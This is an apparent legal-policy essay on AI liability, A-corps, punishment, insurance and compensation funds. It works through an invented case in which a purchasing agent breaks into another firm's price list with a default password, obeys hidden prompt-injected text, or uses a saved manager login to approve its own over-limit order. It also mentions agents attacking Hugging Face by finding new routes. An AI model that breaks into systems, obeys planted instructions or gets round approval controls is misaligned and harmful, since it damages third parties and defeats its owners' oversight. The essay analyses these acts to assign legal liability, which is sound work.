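Arbel and colleagues give the best reason not to limit liability to the humans behind an AI system. They ask what would happen if a Walmart employee went on a killing spree and the law could punish only Walmart. Sometimes the company could have prevented the killings by hiring or supervising more carefully, and then it should be liable. But often only the employee could reasonably have prevented them.

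The same reasoning suggests four conditions that should be met before an AI system is held liable in place of a person. The first is that no human could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. The system must also change its conduct in response to sanctions, be something a court can identify and distinguish from other systems, and hold assets that the court can reach.

The condition about prevention decides most cases. The travel company whose agent changed hotels' records should pay if it didn't use the read-only password, even if the agent flagrantly disobeyed its instructions. The question of whether anything else should be liable arises only for the few breaches that the password would not have stopped.

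Researchers could test the condition about sanctions by replaying an incident with and without a truthful notice that the agent's own budget would pay for any damage, and seeing whether the notice changed what the agent did. Arbel and colleagues report that language models adapt as legal penalties change in an online simulation they built. That is encouraging, but the simulation puts the penalties in front of the model. In a real incident, the model would have to take them into account while focused on a task, and Anthropic's replays suggest that even a direct reminder can soon lose much of its effect.

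If a system meets only some of the conditions, liability can still serve part of its purpose. A system that has money but ignores sanctions can compensate a victim, though an insurance policy would do that just as well. One that responds to sanctions but owns nothing might still behave better if it could lose its access to tools. Today's agents own nothing, and courts have no agreed way of telling them apart, so none of them meets all four conditions.

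### Convicting an AI system

Punishment is harder to justify than compensation, because a conviction also condemns the defendant. Hallevy would let a court convict an AI system that met a functional test of intention. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch examined the idea more sceptically in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They focused on what they called hard AI crimes, in which an AI system does something that would be a crime if a human did it, and prosecutors can't trace it to any guilty person.

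Abbott and Sarch set three conditions for punishing an AI system. The punishment must do some good, for instance by deterring crime or publicly condemning the harm. It must not violate limits such as the rule against punishing anyone more than they deserve. And there must be no better alternative.

They thought the first condition could be met even if AI systems felt nothing. If courts could destroy a valuable AI system or stop its owner from profiting from it, developers and owners would take more care. The people behind the system would respond to the threat, not the system itself.

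The objection from desert is that an AI system cannot deserve punishment because it has no guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch offered several replies. The law could attribute the developers' mental states to the system, as it attributes employees' mental states to companies. Legislators could create strict liability offences. Courts could also examine how the system handles information and goals, and treat it as intending a result if the result was its goal and it adjusted its conduct to bring it about. The last reply would cover many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they kept looking for new routes when old ones closed. Attributing developers' mental states would help much less, because in a hard AI crime the developers had no criminal intention to attribute.

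Abbott and Sarch concluded that punishing AI would be coherent but, for now, a mistake, because it fails the third condition. Convicting machines would require sweeping legal changes and might weaken the message that a conviction sends. Modest changes to the laws that apply to people would achieve most of the benefit. For example, a statute could require every risky AI system to have a named responsible person, who would commit an offence by failing to supervise it properly.

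That conclusion still looks right, since a regulator could order a company to switch off or retrain a dangerous model without a trial. *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025) adds the practical objection that nobody can fine an AI system separately from the company that owns it. An A-corp would weaken that objection because it would have its own money, though any fine would still reduce the value of its human owner's stake.

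Ying Hu goes further in *Robot Criminals* (2019) and would consider criminal liability for robots that can make significant moral decisions, explain them to humans and act without immediate supervision. Christina Mulligan has also argued that punishing a robot could satisfy victims' need for revenge. A court ceremony to destroy one copy of a model might comfort some victims, but it would seem absurd to anyone who knew other copies were still running.

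### Empty shells

Critics' most serious practical worry is that companies would use AI systems' legal personhood to avoid paying. Chesterman warns that if a self-driving car were a legal person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Mukherjee and Chang describe a proposal that comes close to encouraging this, in which an AI entity would carry insurance and its human creators would be liable only for egregious conduct.

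Something similar happened without AI when the International Tin Council ran out of money in 1985, owing brokers and banks hundreds of millions of pounds. The Council was an organisation of states that tried to keep the price of tin stable, and it had its own legal personality. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the member states did not have to pay its debts. The creditors later accepted a settlement worth much less than they had claimed.

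Limited assets also weaken deterrence. Suppose an A-corp holds $20,000, and its manager can save $12,000 by taking a shortcut that has a 10% chance of doing $500,000 of damage to a stranger. The expected damage is $50,000, far more than the saving, but the company can lose only what it has.

Expected loss to the company = 10% × $20,000 = $2,000.

A manager that cared only about the company's money would take the shortcut. The company would need more than $120,000 at stake to deter the manager, because 10% of $120,000 equals the saving. The company would need $500,000 to compensate the victim in full. These figures hold only if the victim always finds the company and wins. If only half of victims found the company and won, it would take more than $240,000 to deter the manager.

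The usual remedies are minimum capital, compulsory insurance and the courts' power to make owners pay when they abuse a company. Each would help, but given the figures, a token deposit would not be enough. A developer could also put every risky job into a separate A-corp with few assets. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* describes a hypothetical company that creates hundreds of AI persons to collect copyrights, and the same method would work for avoiding debts.

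A safer rule would make the AI entity's liability additional to everyone else's. A developer that trained a model carelessly would owe the victim as much as it would if the entity didn't exist, and the victim would draw on the entity's assets only when no person was liable or the liable person couldn't pay. Arbel and colleagues come fairly close to this, since their proposal keeps owners and developers liable for their own faults. Under this rule, companies would have much less reason to use an AI entity as a shield against liability.

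### From duties to rights

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against AI personhood in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accepted that a legislature could create synthetic persons and choose which rights and duties to give them. But they argued that such persons could injure people and be impossible to hold to account, and that their legal rights might interfere with protecting people. They saw no moral benefit large enough to justify that risk.

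Legal personality granted for a limited purpose can expand. Legislators gave it to companies mainly for trade, but American courts later recognised company rights that have little to do with trade. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court held that companies have a constitutional right to spend money on political speech. An A-corp might claim the same right and use it to oppose regulation of AI.

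O'Keefe replies that the law can coherently give something duties without rights. A legislature could therefore impose duties before deciding about rights. That works for a duty to obey the law but not for liability to pay damages, because an entity that pays damages must own something, and ownership is a right. The entity would also need some way to contest claims, or anyone could take its money by accusing it.

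O'Keefe's legal actors have no rights and somebody else has to pay, whereas A-corps can pay only because they have rights to own property, make contracts and go to court. The objection about rights is therefore much stronger against A-corps. A related fear is that A-corps might come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could tax them and that humans would keep the vote. This is reassuring only if A-corps have no say in politics, so a statute creating them should expressly rule that out.

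### Doing the same work with insurance

Victims mostly need money, and legislation can provide it without making the AI system a legal person. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim. The victim doesn't have to prove that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then claim against the manufacturer or whoever else was at fault. None of this requires deciding what the car intended or whether it counts as one system or several.

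A similar law could require anyone who runs an AI agent with access to payments or other people's computers to insure it. Along these lines, Chesterman recommends traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security for potential harm. Insurers would charge more for agents with a record of exceeding their limits, so operators would have a reason to choose agents that stay within them.

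Insurers need data on how often agents do damage and how much it costs, and they may refuse to cover an event in which thousands of copies fail in the same way on the same day. An A-corp would need insurance against the same events, so legal personhood doesn't avoid these problems.

A fund could compensate people harmed by an ownerless AI agent, which seems the best candidate for being made liable itself because there is nobody to insure it. In Britain the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers finance, compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. Developers and hosting companies could pay into a similar fund for AI agents, and the law could let the fund seize whatever an ownerless agent had in its wallet. That money would help cover the cost of the harm without making the agent a legal person, much as the proceeds do when a court sells an abandoned ship.

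Neither a fund nor an insurance policy would give the agent itself a reason to behave. Arbel and colleagues' case will be much stronger if agents come to run long projects with their own budgets, and if experiments show that the prospect of losing those budgets restrains them.

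## How would one case come out under the different tests?

In this invented case, a wholesaler of catering equipment buys stock through an AI agent supplied by a software developer. The agent may not place an order above €50,000 unless a manager logs in to the purchasing system and approves it. One night, while nobody is watching, the agent looks for coffee machines. To compare prices, it gets into another company's private price list by trying a default password that the company has never changed. Half an hour later, it orders 2,000 machines from a supplier at €200 each, or €400,000 in total. The hacked company spends €250,000 on investigators and securing its system. The supplier does not know about the agent's limit and has filled orders of this size for the wholesaler before.

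The case has three versions, which differ only in how the order got past the approval rule. In version A, the wholesaler's staff coded the check wrongly, so it compares the limit with the price of one machine instead of the total. In version B, the agent follows hidden instructions on the supplier's web page, disguised as a message from a manager, to order the machines and approve the order with a login that the real manager had saved in the browser. In version C, the check is coded correctly and nobody has planted instructions, but the agent uses the saved login to approve its own order.

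### Version A: the coding error

Investigators can prove the error by running the order through the check again. The order passes at €200, and the check stops it once someone corrects the code. The transcript shows that the agent submitted the order for checking and received clearance, so it followed the approval rule as far as it could.

The error does not explain the break-in, which happened earlier and had nothing to do with approvals. If the developer designed the agent to stay out of other people's systems, the agent departed from its instructions by breaking in, even in version A. Investigators therefore have to find the cause of each act separately.

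Under English law the wholesaler is almost certainly bound by the order, because its familiar size and usual price gave the supplier no reason to suspect the private spending limit. In *Hartog v Colin and Shields* (1939), by contrast, a buyer could not enforce an offer of hare skins because he must have known that the seller had mistakenly quoted a price per pound instead of per piece.

California reaches the same result by statute. Section 1633.14, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets programs form a contract even if no individual reviewed their actions. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* considers a user who asks an agent for running shoes under $100, only for the agent to buy a pair for £250. The law firm concludes that the user is responsible by default, because the model statute behind California's rule treats the program as the user's tool.

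However, California courts are more willing than English courts to undo a contract made by mistake. In *Donovan v. RRL Corporation* (2001), the California Supreme Court excused a car dealer from selling a Jaguar that a newspaper had advertised for $12,000 too little. The buyer had not known of the error, but the court found that enforcing the sale would be unconscionable. The wholesaler would struggle to show that enforcing its contract would be unconscionable, since it gets 2,000 saleable machines at a normal price. If it can resell them for only €340,000, it has lost €60,000.

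EU countries apply their own contract law. In a country that enacted UNCITRAL's model law, the wholesaler would be bound too, since the supplier had no reason to think the order was unexpected.

The hacked company is in a much weaker position than the supplier. The faulty check is clear evidence of carelessness, but a correct one would not have prevented the break-in. The hacked company needs to identify another missing precaution, such as restricting the agent to a list of approved websites. A court might well accept that argument, but English and Californian courts rarely compensate a stranger's purely financial loss in negligence, and the developer can rely on the same rule. In England, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system either.

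In the EU, companies cannot claim compensation under the new product liability directive, so their claims depend on national law. French courts can award damages for purely financial loss caused by carelessness. The main German rule, section 823 of the Civil Code, protects property and certain other rights but does not cover purely financial loss.

California's anti-hacking statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, looks more promising for the hacked company. According to Shouse Law Group, damages can include the cost of checking whether anyone altered or deleted data, which is much of what the company spent. But the defendant must have acted knowingly, and nobody at the wholesaler or the developer knew about the break-in.

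A recent decision bears on which of them accessed the computer. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser assistant shopped on Amazon for customers, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant sent screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, which sent back instructions. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the court held that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

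By that reasoning, the wholesaler accessed the hacked company's computer if the agent worked through the wholesaler's machines. If the developer's servers contacted the hacked company directly, the developer may have accessed it instead. Identifying who accessed the computer doesn't establish the missing knowledge. Perplexity's customers had asked it to go to Amazon, whereas nobody asked this agent to enter a private price list. Stockopedia reports that one of the judges asked during argument, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court could decide the appeal without answering that question.

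The ruling was also preliminary and left contract and tort claims open. An industry association complained that the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). California's courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of a California statute.

The hacked company's best claim may be in contract. Suppose its login page required visitors to accept terms forbidding unauthorised use, and the agent clicked to accept. If the wholesaler is bound by its agent's order, it should also be bound by its agent's click, and contract law compensates financial loss. No settled authority applies this reasoning to an intruding agent. The wholesaler would also argue that the hacked company was partly at fault for leaving its password unchanged. Mishcon de Reya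 reports that the UK taskforce's final statement treats contributory negligence as a partial defence to claims over AI, so an English court could reduce the damages on a negligence claim.

Nobody has committed a crime in version A. The English and American computer offences that might apply require that a human intended the access or at least knew about it. A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems likewise requires member states to punish intentional access. It also makes a company liable when poor supervision allowed "a person under its authority" to commit the offence, but an AI agent is not a person.

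### Version B: the hidden text

The purchasing system's log looks the same in version B as in version C, because in both the agent used the manager's saved login. The difference is in the agent's transcript, which contains the hidden text shortly before the order. Researchers can replay the run without the text, and if the agent no longer places the order, that confirms the text's effect. The wholesaler should save a copy of the web page quickly, since whoever planted the text can delete it.

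Whether the order is binding depends on who planted the text that led to it. If the supplier did, it cannot enforce the order, because it obtained the order by fraud. If a stranger tampered with the supplier's page without its knowledge, the answer is less certain. The order could be treated like one placed by an employee whom a fraudster tricked, which usually binds the employer, or like one sent by a forger in the employer's name, which does not.

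The agent is more like the tricked buyer, because the wholesaler gave it the account and let it read strangers' pages. According to FindLaw, California's section 1633.9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person", and a security procedure can help prove that. The supplier would cite the manager's login. The wholesaler could answer that the login shows only which account was used, and that the supplier was better placed to notice text on its own page. The supplier would probably win, but no leading case settles the point. A judge would also want to know why a stranger would try to win the supplier an order.

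The hidden text does not help the hacked company here, because the agent read it after the break-in. The company's claims against the wholesaler and the developer are the same as in version A.

The result would change if the agent had read the page first and text on it had directed the agent to the hacked company's price list. The outsider would then have knowingly caused the access, which section 502 covers, and would owe the clean-up costs in California. In England, the hacked company could try a claim for intentionally inflicted economic harm, which allows for purely financial loss but has uncertain limits. The company would have to find the outsider to pursue either claim. The wholesaler would be in a stronger position, because a California jury could assign much of the fault to the outsider and an English court might find that the outsider's act had broken the chain of causation.

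Whoever planted the text has probably committed a crime. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a false statement can be fraudulent even if only a machine receives it. California's section 502 defines "access" to include instructing a computer, which is what the hidden text did. Germany has a separate offence of computer fraud because its ordinary fraud offence requires that a human be deceived. The wholesaler's staff have committed no offence.

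### Version C: the saved login

To prove version C, investigators have to rule out the other two. They test whether the check works, search everything the agent read for planted text, and find out where the manager was, in case the manager approved the order and now regrets it. They also replay the task with the limit restated, or with the login removed, to see how readily the agent gets round the rule. The saved login was a set-up fault, but it only gave the agent an opportunity to break the rule.

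The wholesaler is bound, as in version A. The supplier could not tell that the agent had approved its own order. The false approval is not deceit by the wholesaler, because nobody there knew of it or was reckless about whether it was true.

A written agreement between the wholesaler and the supplier could produce a different result. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) drafted *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* for the European Law Institute. Under these terms, a business would not be bound by an "unexpected outcome". They acknowledge that the phrase has no uniform meaning, and the institute has not adopted their draft. The broadest reading covers malfunctions, outside interference and errors, which could release the wholesaler in all three versions. The narrowest covers only unexpected actions that result from a system's ability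 to learn and not from a defect or error. That would release the wholesaler only in version C, if investigators traced the agent's conduct to what it had learned.

The narrow reading would give the wholesaler a reason to describe every mistake as disobedience, and the supplier could not check this without the wholesaler's records. The draft offers other definitions, including one based on the limits the user has set. It would also have each business promise to set its system's limits as the contract requires. If the contract included the €50,000 limit, the wholesaler in version A might not be bound by the order but still owe damages for the badly coded check.

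The wholesaler has its best complaint against the developer in Version C, because the developer's product got round a working control. The outcome would depend largely on their contract. Proskauer notes that early suppliers of such agents disclaimed responsibility for what their products did and even asked users to indemnify them. Courts do not enforce every such term. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 often requires a supplier's standard exclusions to be reasonable.

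The hacked company also has better evidence against the developer. The agent got round two access controls in one night, which supports an argument that the developer should have found and corrected the tendency. California's AB 316 prevents the developer from answering that the agent acted autonomously. But the company's loss is purely financial, which remains an obstacle. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes extending the duty of care to economic harm when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Getting into a private system with a guessed password would be a strong candidate. Courts have not adopted the proposal.

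Nobody has committed a crime in version C either, although a human clerk who did the same might have. In the *Allison* case (1999), the House of Lords held that an employee who was allowed to view some customer accounts could commit a computer offence by viewing others. The manager who saved the login was careless, but that is not an offence.

| Question | A: coding error | B: hidden text | C: saved login | Where laws differ or the answer is unsettled |
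|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shows the cause of the order? | The faulty check passes the order again | Planted text in the transcript, and replays without it | A sound check and no planted text | Replays may need the developer's help |
| Is the wholesaler bound? | Yes | No if the supplier planted the text; otherwise probably | Yes | California is readier than England to undo a mistake; EU countries use their own contract law |
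| Can the hacked company recover from the wholesaler? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | French law is more open to financial loss; accepted website terms might support a contract claim |
| From the developer? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not, but with better evidence | Same difference over financial loss |
| From an outsider? | There is none | Only if the text led to the break-in | There is none | California's statute gives the clearest claim |
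| Has anyone committed a crime? | No | Probably whoever planted the text | No | The definition of fraud on a machine varies |

### If the agent acted through an A-corp

Now suppose the agent acts through an A-corp, the AI-run company that Arbel and colleagues propose. The wholesaler owns it and has put in €100,000. Suppose also that the statute makes an A-corp liable for any act by its agents that would be a wrong if a human did it, and that this liability covers financial loss. The hacked company then has a good claim in all three versions, but the A-corp cannot pay all of it.

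Shortfall = €250,000 − €100,000 = €150,000.

That is still €100,000 more than the hacked company would probably recover today. But if the A-corp refused the coffee machines and owed the supplier €50,000 in lost profit, its debts would total €300,000. Each creditor would receive a third of what it was owed, so the hacked company would get about €83,000.

Compulsory insurance would close the original gap if the policy paid at least €150,000 on top of the A-corp's own money. A €50,000 policy would leave the hacked company €100,000 short. Even a large enough policy might not pay, because section 533 of California's Insurance Code bars insurers from covering a loss caused by the insured's wilful act. If a court treated the agent's purpose as the A-corp's own, the insurer could refuse to pay for the kind of break-in the insurance was meant to cover. The statute requiring the insurance would have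 to make the insurer pay the victim anyway.

Making the owner fully liable would also cover the shortfall, because the wholesaler would pay the remaining €150,000. Arbel and colleagues prefer limited liability, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, but they would accept unlimited liability if it proved necessary. A compromise is the double liability that shareholders in American national banks once had, under which they could lose as much again as they had invested. The wholesaler would then pay another €100,000, leaving the hacked company €50,000 short.

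Without such a rule, the hacked company would have to persuade a court to disregard the A-corp's separate personality. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York court refused to make the owner of several small taxi companies pay, holding that it was not enough that each company had few assets and only the minimum insurance. English courts are even less willing to disregard a company's separate personality.

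The A-corp's digital keys could also change the result for the supplier. If the agent's key carried a public limit of €50,000, the supplier's software would reject the order. But in version C, the agent might have found a manager's unrestricted key instead of a saved login, and the software would then accept the order.

### Which answers depend on disobedience

Whether the wholesaler must honour the order under the ordinary rules of contract depends on what the supplier could reasonably believe, not on whether the system disobeyed. The disobedience also does not help the hacked company overcome the rule on financial loss, whose application depends on the kind of loss the company suffered. It does not make anyone at the wholesaler or the developer a criminal either, because criminal liability depends on what particular people knew.

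Whether the agent disobeyed does affect which business, the wholesaler or the developer, ends up paying for the unwanted order. In version A the wholesaler's own staff made the error, while in version C the wholesaler can argue that the developer supplied a faulty agent. Disobedience could also decide the case under a contract that used the narrowest definition of an unexpected outcome, or under an insurance policy that excluded wilful acts. The wholesaler and the developer may therefore spend a great deal of money arguing over whether the agent disobeyed, while the supplier and the hacked company have little interest in the question.
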